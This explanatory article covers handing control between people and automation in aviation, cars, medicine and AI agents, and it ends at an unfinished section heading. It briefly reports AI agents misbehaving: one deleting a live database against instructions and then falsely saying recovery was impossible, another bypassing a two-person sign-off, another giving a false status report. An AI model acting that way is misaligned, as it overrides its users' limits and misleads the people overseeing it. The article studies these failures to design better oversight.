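# How to hand control between people and AI systems, and why it so often fails

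## What a control handover is and how it fails

A control handover is any transfer of a task between a machine and a person. An airline pilot gives the autopilot the job of holding height and heading after take-off, and takes the job back before landing. Cars that steer themselves on motorways involve similar transfers, as does hospital software that flags deteriorating patients. The newest case is the AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Engineers study handovers because accidents happen during them even when the machine and the person would each have coped alone.

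A handover is called a takeover when the person takes the task from the machine, and a hand-back when the person returns it. Most research deals with takeovers, but hand-backs can go just as badly. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) lists the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya. The crew had accidentally selected go-around mode, the setting for abandoning a landing, and tried to continue the approach by hand. They then engaged the autopilot. Because it was still in go-around mode, it trimmed the nose up while the crew were pushing the nose down, and the aircraft stalled.

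Control (who is acting on the task), authority (who may act) and responsibility (who answers for the result) are separate, and a handover can move one without the others. An airline captain keeps authority and responsibility while the autopilot has control. Software can also gain control that nobody meant to authorise. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an Amazon coding agent that inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a two-person sign-off.

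Handovers also differ in how they start. Some are planned, as when a driver knows the automation will stop at the motorway exit. Some begin with a takeover request, the machine's signal that a person must take over now or soon. In others the person steps in unasked, by grabbing the wheel or stopping the agent. The hardest kind follows a silent failure, where the machine goes wrong without any signal and the person has to notice the problem.

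A silent failure can look like ordinary work, as in a coding session analysed in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026). The agent tried to read a script through the wrong path, although its own earlier search had located the file. Later it reported that a login setup was missing, although it had already inspected source code that contained the setup. The failed read was visible as a failure, but the false report looked like any other status update, and a supervisor would catch it only by checking it against the code. A supervisor who caught it would still have to decide whether to take control, check the agent's later claims more closely or let it carry on. After a takeover, the supervisor would also have to decide when to give the work back.

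### The stages of a takeover

A takeover has six stages: noticing, looking, understanding, choosing, acting and stabilising. In a hypothetical example, Mara is reading on her phone while her car drives itself along a motorway, in a mode that allows her to look away. Roadworks close her lane ahead, and the car sounds a chime.

She first has to notice the chime and not mistake it for an incoming message, or the later steps won't happen. Then she has to look at the road, but a flashing symbol on the dashboard can keep her eyes there while the cones get closer. Once she sees the cones, she still has to understand that her lane ends, that a lorry is coming up in the next lane, and that the car will not steer around the cones for her. Drivers can look straight at a scene and misread it, sometimes because of mode confusion, a false belief about what the machine is doing or who is in control.

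Then she has to choose what to do. With the lorry alongside, she should brake, but a hurried driver may change lanes instead. Even if she chooses correctly, she can touch the pedal too lightly or jerk the wheel as she brakes. Once the car has missed the cones, Mara still has to stabilise it at a sensible speed in a clear lane. At this point drivers overcorrect and weave, or hand the task back before the roadworks have ended.

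Researchers find some of these stages much easier to measure than others. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviews 71 papers and sorts their measures into three broader phases. Orientation covers the shift of attention to the road, which experimenters time by tracking the driver's eyes. Initialisation covers the first conscious response. Its best-known measure is takeover time, which runs from the request, or from the event that calls for action, to the first deliberate control input. Experimenters most often count an input as deliberate once the driver turns the wheel 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal through 10 per cent of its travel. Action execution runs to the end of the manoeuvre, and its usual measures are how steadily the car holds its lane and how close it comes to a collision.

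Understanding and choosing can be observed only indirectly, for example by timing the driver's first glance at the side mirror, as three of the 71 papers did. The most common time measure, used in 30 papers, stopped when the driver switched the automation off, so Mara could score well on it without having seen the lorry.

Aviation researchers had described a similar sequence decades earlier. Gawron reproduces five questions that Barnhart and colleagues proposed in 1975 for working out the role of automation in an accident: whether the pilot acquired the necessary information, evaluated it properly, understood the true state of the aircraft, chose the safest and wisest alternative, and carried it out effectively.

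### Four settings

In driving, the standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and catch silent failures. At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver may look away but must take over when the car issues a request, and a missed request may cause a crash. A Level 4 car does not need a driver to take over as long as it stays within the roads and conditions it was designed for. It has its own fallback, which is what the machine does when it cannot go on and no person takes over. Typically it brings itself to a safe stop, so the driver can ignore a request without causing a crash.

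Aircraft autopilots have the longest record of accidents to learn from, and their users are trained professionals who work in crews. Gawron's list of cases includes an Eastern Air Lines flight near Miami in 1972. The crew were absorbed in an apparent landing gear fault when a light force on the control wheel disengaged the altitude hold. They did not hear the altitude alert, and the aircraft crashed. Near San Francisco in 1985, an engine on a China Airlines 747 lost power, and the autopilot compensated until it reached the limits of its control. This hid the problem until the captain disengaged the autopilot and the aircraft went into a dive, from which the crew recovered. On Air France flight 447, lost over the Atlantic in 2009, the machine started the handover. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* recounts that the automatic system passed control to the crew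 shortly after detecting faulty airspeed readings. Investigators found that a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude was one of the contributing causes.

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a patient. The handover is harder to see here because the clinician usually keeps the authority to order treatment, while the software detects problems and does part of the assessment. The clinician takes over by setting the recommendation aside, or when the software defers, which means it passes the case to a person instead of deciding it. The typical danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Some medical machines, such as automated infusion pumps, also carry out the treatment.

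The person who hands a task to an AI agent is often an ordinary user with no training as a supervisor. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this user has to pursue their own goal while overseeing the agent, often through approval prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse one action before it runs. How often the agent stops for a person depends on how someone has configured it. Wang and colleagues analysed 695 documented incidents and concluded that this configuration, not just the model, determines what a user can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails.

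### The out-of-the-loop problem

In all four settings, the person can become less able to take over because the machine usually performs well. A person who watches a machine do a task loses awareness of the situation and, over time, the skill to do the task. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about operators in industrial process plants. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator whatever they could not think how to automate. That usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

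Bainbridge's first worry was that operators would lose their skills. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

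Even an operator whose skills are intact may lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and must act on minimal information.

Asking the operator to watch more carefully does not solve this. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the computer is there because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also wanted automatic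 systems to "fail obviously", since a controller that compensates for a fault hides it until recovery is difficult. The 747 incident two years later closely fits that description.

Bainbridge reasoned from scattered studies, but Endsley and Kiris (1995) ran an experiment. They gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that supplies expert-like decisions, and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on, took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while using the system. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because people who only receive a decision do not work through the situation as they would if they had to make it. Designers can't rely on refresher training to fix this,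 since passivity can set in within one session, long before skills fade.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If passivity causes the harm, then the more of a task a machine does, the worse people should perform when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided a task into four steps: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a step or extended to later steps.

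For each experiment, they ranked the conditions once by degree of automation and once by outcome, then computed the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1).

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments with data | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
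| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation went with better routine work and, less consistently, with worse recovery. This trade-off is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The correlations measure how consistently the conditions kept the same order, not the size of the loss, so a loss of half a second can count as much as a disaster.

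The strongest correlations came from six experiments that compared systems that analyse information for the person with systems that select the action. The correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after failure fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing actions wherever recovery matters. That is sensible advice, but they looked for this distinction after seeing the main results, in a small subset of the data. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts.

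Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) addressed that last weakness in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed operating crews ran realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator with different degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with automation, and the expected harm to performance in failures did not appear.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not tested a failure of the automation. A valve in the plant stuck while the computerised procedures kept working, and a working aid would be expected to help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They added that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the awareness test had crews identify the important readings rather than report their current values. The crews'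 own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop trouble with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

The objection about the valve seems to rule out reading the simulator study as a refutation. But evidence on experts is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues themselves called the question open for real work settings.

A larger experiment, again with students, has since supported the effect. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths; for the other half, it resolved the conflicts itself. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts and silently missed the same six. Students who had only the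 highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster.

AI agents fall on the risky side of the boundary because they select actions and carry them out. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the out-of-the-loop problem already affects the people who oversee agents, and cite developers who become "cognitively distant from the code they must review". Much of their evidence comes from self-reports and studies of overreliance, not from experiments that vary how much an agent does and then make it fail. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) are more cautious in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*. They note that researchers established the lumberjack effect with people trained for one bounded task, while generative AI serves untrained users on tasks of every kind, so the effect might persist, intensify or change form. It seems safer for designers to assume that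 it persists, because an agent's user has usually had even less part in choosing the actions than the students had.

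## Deciding whether and when a person should take over

People are bad at recovering when a machine they have only been watching fails, so a designer should first decide whether to rely on a person at all. There are four basic arrangements, and many systems combine them. For example, a coding agent may edit files freely but wait for approval before it deletes anything.

| The person... | Example | What has to hold |
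|---|---|---|
| approves each action | An agent that shows each command before running it | The person can judge the action from what the prompt shows |
| watches and steps in | Partial automation in cars | The person notices silent failures in time |
| waits to be asked | Conditional automation in cars | The machine recognises its limits early enough |
| is never needed for rescue | A driverless taxi | The machine can always reach a safe state by itself |

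Requiring a person's approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* recounts how, in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. An approval prompt would have given someone the chance to refuse the deletion. But every action that needs approval interrupts someone, and a person who sees many prompts may stop reading them. Giving the agent no access to the live database is better still.

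When a person watches the machine, it does not need to interrupt them, and they can catch errors that it does not detect. But they have to stay attentive for long periods when little happens, which Bainbridge thought people could not do. Watching works best in short sessions, or where the person still does part of the task.

A person who steps in only when the system alerts them can spend the rest of their time on other things, which is often the reason for automating. But the system can alert them only to problems it detects, and the person then starts without knowing what has been happening.

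In the last arrangement, safety does not depend on anyone responding. The machine needs a fallback for anything that may happen, which makes it expensive and usually limits where it can work. People can still help. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, employs remote staff whom its cars can contact about a confusing scene. The company compared this to a "phone-a-friend" in a 2024 blog post quoted in Oregon Legislature records. The software keeps control of the car and does not rely solely on the staff's answer.

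### Should carmakers skip conditional automation?

The best-known argument for skipping the handover comes from a trial described in Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). In autumn 2012, when Waymo was still a Google project, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees outside the team for the freeway part of their commute. Many of them used their phones, looked out of the window or napped, according to TechSpot's *Waymo's self-driving cars won't make you take over in an emergency*. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said they found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". In remarks reproduced in Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, he added that the better driver assistance becomes, the more likely people are to trust it too much. In 2013 the project committed to cars that need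 no driver.

This is a company's account of its own strategy, without published measurements. The commuters were also supposed to be supervising, so the trial is better evidence about partial than conditional automation. Still, a driver who is allowed to look away will know even less about the road. In return, conditional automation gives the driver a takeover request and some time to respond, so the argument depends on whether that time is enough.

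General Motors has reached a similar position. It plans to let drivers look away from the road on motorways from 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ. "We are not developing L3 autonomy," its product chief, Sterling Anderson, said, as reported by Walford (2026) in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. Anderson wants to go straight from systems that need a ready human to systems that do not. According to earlier reports on the programme, drivers would still take over at off-ramps and in complex city traffic. However, missing one of these handovers should only delay the driver, not cause a crash.

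The case for conditional automation is that it gives drivers something useful before full autonomy is ready. In *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023), BMW Group promised more comfort and safety from a system that let drivers turn to other activities at up to 60 km/h. The low limit helps because a car at 60 km/h needs about a quarter of the braking distance it needs at 120 km/h. Carmakers can also take responsibility for crashes, as Mercedes did by accepting full liability while its Drive Pilot system was active, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026).

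Few buyers wanted conditional automation at the price carmakers charged. In early 2026, heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported that BMW and Mercedes were the only carmakers offering it in Germany, and that both were dropping it from their revised flagships. BMW had charged 6,000 euros for a system that worked only on motorways with separated carriageways and, according to BMWBLOG, not in construction zones or rain. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported that BMW was still not selling it in November, though development continued. Mercedes removed its system, Drive Pilot, from the new S-Class and then from the revised EQS, and 凤凰网 reports that the company now intends to go straight to Level 4 after 2030.

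Drive Pilot had also been the only certified Level 3 system in the United States, according to InsideEVs. WardsAuto reports that it worked only up to 40 mph in California and Nevada, and that Mercedes blamed the difficulty of certifying it state by state and its limited value to customers. 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) reports that a third carmaker, Stellantis, shelved a system that had never reached the market. As of December 2026, no current model on sale in Germany or the United States seems to offer a conditional system.

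China is moving the other way, though so far with pilots and tests. The government approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. A fleet of one of them, an Arcfox saloon, had driven more than 150,000 km on designated routes by mid-October 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026) reports that Volkswagen has a permit to test in the city of Hefei and wants the technology ready by 2027. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) describes a BYD test programme at higher speeds, where a late takeover is far more dangerous. A mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect in July 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving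 standard public* (2026).

The European withdrawals are weak evidence against conditional handovers, because the carmakers cited cost, demand and regulation, not crashes. They sell more capable partial automation instead, the arrangement Google gave up on in 2013.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people and AI together did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The meta-analysis drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, each of which had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Designers often keep a person in the loop because they assume that two judges are better than one, and these results do not support that as a general rule.

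When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone did better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 standard deviations. One explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it, while people who are worse at the task overrule the AI when it is right.

The combinations reduced performance on decisions, such as classifying an image, and did better on creating content, though only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creation. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly predate current models. In nearly all of them, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the subtasks between person and machine in advance. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence against having a person check everything,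 but it provides little evidence about giving some cases to the person and the rest to the machine.

Newer medical experiments fit the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave difficult cases to 50 physicians. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those with only their usual resources scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the second group. The benefit to physicians was clearer in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), for which Everett and colleagues built a system specifically for working with clinicians. Accuracy rose from 75 per cent to between 82 and 85 per cent, but the AI alone still did better, at 90 per cent.

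A person who does worse than the AI system on average may still do better on certain cases, and a good handover rule would pick out those cases.

### A rule for when to hand over

Suppose a machine is about to make a decision, and an error would cause a loss L. The machine errs with probability p_m. If it hands over, the interruption costs c and the person errs with probability p_h. Letting the machine continue has an expected cost of p_m × L, and handing over has an expected cost of c + p_h × L. The machine should therefore hand over when

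p_m × L > c + p_h × L

or, dividing by L, when p_m > p_h + c/L.

Suppose an error causes a loss L of 1000 and interrupting the person causes a loss c of 5, in the same unit, so that c/L is 0.5 per cent. If the person is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the machine should hand over once its own chance of error passes 2.5 per cent. If the person is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the threshold is 10.5 per cent. A machine with a 6 per cent chance of error should therefore hand over to the first person, which cuts the expected loss from 60 to 25, but not to the second, which would raise it to 105.

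The probability p_h is the error rate of a person who has just been interrupted, perhaps with a phone in hand and no idea what the machine was doing. Designers who use the error rate of an alert expert instead will hand over too often. The same arithmetic shows the value of preparation. If a good briefing cuts p_h from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, it reduces the expected loss by 80 at every handover, far more than the interruption itself adds.

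The interruption matters more when the loss from an error is small. If that loss is only 50, c/L is 10 per cent, and even the person who errs 2 per cent of the time is worth interrupting only when the machine's chance of error exceeds 12 per cent. An agent therefore has little reason to ask about the name of a temporary file, however unsure it is.

Stopping may be a third choice. If a safe stop in the first example would mean a loss of 20, it would be better than leaving the machine in control, at 60, or handing over to the better person, at 25. A car on a fast motorway may have no way to stop with so small a loss, but a software agent can often pause with almost none.

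The rule assumes that an error does the same harm whoever makes it, and that the machine's estimate of its own chance of error, p_m, is accurate. The second assumption is harder to meet. In a silent failure, the estimate is low precisely when the true value is high, so no choice of threshold will make the rule work.

### Learning when to defer

Researchers have tried to learn the rule from data instead of estimating each term by hand. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) called this learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. Older systems handed the person any case where the model was unsure. Madras and colleagues trained the model to account for the person's likely error too, since deferring doesn't help if the person also gets the case wrong.

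Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned this into a standard classification problem. They add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. For each training example, the loss has two parts:

loss = −log q(correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

where q is the probability the model assigns. The first part rewards the model for knowing the answer, and the second rewards deferring on examples that the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best possible rule: defer when the expert's chance of being right on this case exceeds that of the model's best answer. It is the trigger rule with a free interruption. To learn it, the model needs examples of the expert's own decisions, which many organisations never record.

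*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) presents CoDoC, a system that lets an existing medical AI defer to clinicians without being retrained. CoDoC needs only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for a set of past cases. It uses these to learn at which scores the clinician is more likely than the AI to be right. On British mammograms, it cut false positives by 25 per cent compared with the usual two readers, without missing more cancers, and would have reduced the clinicians' reading by about two thirds.

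That test was retrospective, using readings that clinicians had made in their normal work without knowing of any deferral. Clinicians who receive only cases that are hard for a machine may behave differently, and their error rate could rise or fall.

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a simpler division of labour on more than 105,000 women in routine breast screening. An AI scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. On suspicious images, the radiologists could also see the AI's marks. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent.

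Finding more cancers is not clearly a benefit if the extra ones would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, those found between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The results show that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the control group. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both.

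This is the strongest trial evidence for using AI to decide how much human attention a case gets. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test leaving any case to the AI alone. The radiologists were also doing their usual job and did not have to take back control or act within seconds.

### Do agents ask for help at the right moments?

An AI agent that never asks for help is effectively working alone, so its judgement about when to ask matters a great deal. Several benchmarks now measure part of that judgement by withholding something the agent needs.

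*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that each lacked exactly one fact and had them choose the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50 per cent of the time on logic and planning. Models that could solve a complete problem could not always identify what was missing from the incomplete version.

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from real software issues and gave coding agents a simulated user who knew them. Agents that asked the user questions recovered much of the performance lost to the missing details. But agents rarely asked unless told to, and they had trouble telling vague instructions from complete ones.

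In *HiL-Bench* (2026), Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues hid the gaps deeper in the task, so that an agent would find missing or contradictory information only after starting work. The score combines the share of questions that address a real obstacle with the share of obstacles the agent asks about, so an agent can't score well by asking constantly. Even leading models did far worse than they did with full information. Training a smaller model to ask better questions improved both its questions and its success rate, which suggests that the weakness is not permanent.

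These benchmarks cover only the easier part of the problem. An agent that asks a question usually keeps control, and the simulated user answers immediately and correctly, so c and p_h are both close to zero. The benchmarks do not test whether an agent would notice that its own work had gone wrong and hand over the task.

Another approach is to have a second program monitor the agent for signs of trouble. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes handing over to a person when an agent repeats the same action, takes unusually long or meets a task too complex for it. The agent succeeded in 75.8 per cent of 512 runs without the monitor and 83.6 per cent of 517 runs with it. But the monitor handed over only three times, and only one of those runs succeeded, so handovers cannot explain the 39 fewer failures. The runs without the monitor lasted about ten millionths of a second each, too short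 for a language model to do anything, so the test was probably a simulation. The triggers are sensible, but this experiment gives little reason to think they work.

### Recent errors as a warning

An agent's chance of error can change during a task. If it misreads a test result, it may edit the wrong file, and the confusing output of that edit may mislead it again. Yan and colleagues build this into a model in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, using a Hawkes process, a type of model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In its simplest form the expected rate of errors at time t is

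λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate, the tᵢ are the times of past errors, and φ is the extra risk from each error, which fades with time. As an invented example, suppose an agent normally makes one error every two hours, and each error adds two per hour to that rate. The added amount halves every ten minutes. Right after an error, the expected rate jumps from 0.5 to 2.5 per hour. If no more errors occur, it drops to 1.5 after ten minutes and 0.75 after half an hour. In the trigger rule, p_m would rise and fall in the same way.

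The full model distinguishes false beliefs about the project from invalid actions, and lets each kind of error raise the rate of the other. Yan and colleagues used two sets of agent records to check whether such a memory improves prediction. The first set contained 163 coding sessions from five software projects. They fitted the model on some of these sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. The second set contained 950 runs of agents facing conflicting goals, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions.

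In both, the model with memory predicted held-out errors better than the same model without it. The gain in log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a model gave to what happened, was 10.0 for the timing of errors in the coding sessions (90 per cent interval 3.0 to 17.6) and 4.2 per 1,000 decisions in the second set (1.9 to 7.0). Per error, the gains are roughly 0.2 and 0.14, so recent errors are a real but modest warning of more errors.

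The result is also provisional. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Their error labels are tentative, and they chose the larger test set after earlier rounds of exploration. Clustered errors also don't prove that one error causes the next, since a difficult stretch of work would produce clusters too. Yan and colleagues cite separate experiments in which planting mistakes in a model's context lowered its later accuracy, but the effect was absent in the versions that reasoned before answering.

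To study when control should change hands, they then simulated a project that either a person or an AI could run. The person is reliable but expensive, and can check the work to make one error less likely to lead to another. A learning algorithm with a memory of when errors occurred chose how hard the person should check and how urgently to switch. When the AI started in control, the learned policy scored −93.6, better than the −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the person started in control, it scored −94.7, better than the −96.0 for leaving the person in control. Without the memory, the same algorithm scored −97.2, worse than leaving the person in control. Two other learning algorithms gained nothing from the memory, so its benefit depends partly on the algorithm.

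The simulation also suggests when to hand the task back. After a cluster of errors, the person may do well to keep checking even when the project looks healthy again, because another error is still more likely than usual. The longer the project goes without errors, the stronger the case for returning control. When handovers are disruptive, whoever has control should keep it longer, which is a reason to require more evidence before switching than a comparison of error rates alone would.

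How long to wait depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. When the AI started in control and errors raised the rate of further errors half as strongly as in the standard setting, the person held control for 0.9 per cent of the time. When the effect was one and a half times as strong as in the standard setting, the person held control for 73.6 per cent of the time. The simulation also assumes that the supervisor learns of every error immediately, that checking works, and that a person who takes over is reliable from the first moment.

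Why mistakes cluster also affects when to hand control back. If earlier mistakes have left false claims in the agent's working notes, someone should correct them before returning control, because waiting will not remove them. If the task is hard, correcting the notes will help less, and the person should probably keep control until the hard part is over.

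## Showing who is in control

A well-timed handover still fails if the person does not know it has happened, or believes it has happened when it has not. Such mistakes are possible because most automated machines have modes, settings in which they respond differently to the same input. For example, when a driver lifts a foot off the accelerator, the car holds its speed if cruise control is on and slows down if it is off. A driver who tapped the brake a minute ago, and forgot that this cancels cruise control, will lift the foot expecting the car to hold its speed, but it will slow down.

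Mode confusion usually develops in three steps. First, the mode changes without the person intending it, because a hand slips onto a switch, the machine changes mode by itself, or it reaches a limit nobody noticed. Then the display makes the change easy to miss, often by only swapping one abbreviation for another. Finally, the person gives an input that would be right in the mode they think is active.

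Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how airline pilots use automation, explained in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) why the problem grows as machines become more capable. With a simple device, people make mode errors by taking an action, such as typing a command, while the device is in the wrong mode. An autopilot can change mode without input from the pilot, so a pilot can also make a mode error by failing to notice a change that needed correcting. Sarter and Woods called it an "automation surprise" when a machine does something its operator did not expect.

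Mode confusion can lead the person and the machine to work against each other, or leave a task that neither is doing. Two air accidents show how each problem happens.

### Nagoya: pilot against autopilot

In 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus, stalled at Nagoya and crashed 100 seconds after a slip of the hand. The times below come from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission.

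| Seconds after the slip | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | At about 1,070 feet, the first officer, flying by hand, accidentally triggers the go-around lever. Thrust rises and the aircraft soon levels off. |
| 13 | Both autopilots come on, with go-around mode still active. |
| 13–31 | The autopilots move the stabiliser almost to its nose-up limit while the first officer pushes the nose down. |
| 43 | The autopilots are off again, but the stabiliser stays where they left it. |
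| 57 | At about 510 feet, the captain takes over. |
| 66 | Thrust increases for a go-around, and the aircraft climbs steeply. |
| 86 | At about 1,730 feet, the nose drops and the aircraft dives. |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. |

The stabiliser is the large horizontal surface at the tail, and the elevators are the smaller hinged surfaces behind it. The first officer's control wheel moved the elevators, while the autopilots moved the stabiliser. The first officer and the autopilots could therefore work against each other, and the aircraft had no warning to alert the crew when this happened.

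The crew knew which mode they were in. The captain told the first officer that he had triggered the lever, told him to disengage it, and twice warned him that the aircraft was in go-around mode. But according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, neither pilot sufficiently understood how the mode worked or what happened when a pilot overrode the autopilot, and the manufacturer's manual was unclear about both. In most modes, pushing the wheel with a force of 15 kilograms would have switched the autopilot off and given the first officer control, but in go-around mode it led the autopilot to trim against him.

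Airbus had reason to know about the danger, because crews and autopilots had worked against each other on the same type of control in serious incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993, Airbus offered airlines a modification that would let a firm push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode too, above 400 feet. But Airbus labelled it "Recommended", so China Airlines decided to install it when the flight computers next needed repair. None of them needed repair before the crash. The Commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft out of its dangerous state. Airbus made it mandatory eight months after the accident.

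### San Francisco: nobody controlling the speed

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew had unintentionally switched off automatic speed control.

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01* describes how this happened. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, which flies the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. That altitude was above the aircraft, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, the system that adjusts engine power, into a mode labelled HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None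 of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

Pulling the levers back was a sensible way to stop an unwanted climb. It became dangerous because the crew then relied on the autothrottle to add power when the aircraft slowed, as it would have in other modes. The crew tried to abandon the landing too late, after the speed had fallen more than 30 knots below the target.

The investigators and the airline disagreed about how much the crew was to blame. The NTSB said the causes were the crew's poor management of the descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and late go-around, and the unintended loss of speed control. It said the automation's complexity contributed, as did inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that the autothrottle should have protected it even in HOLD.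 US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

The two positions are compatible. The pilots should have checked the airspeed, which was on their displays. But a label such as HOLD does not make it clear to a busy pilot that the speed is no longer protected.

### A ship that would not turn

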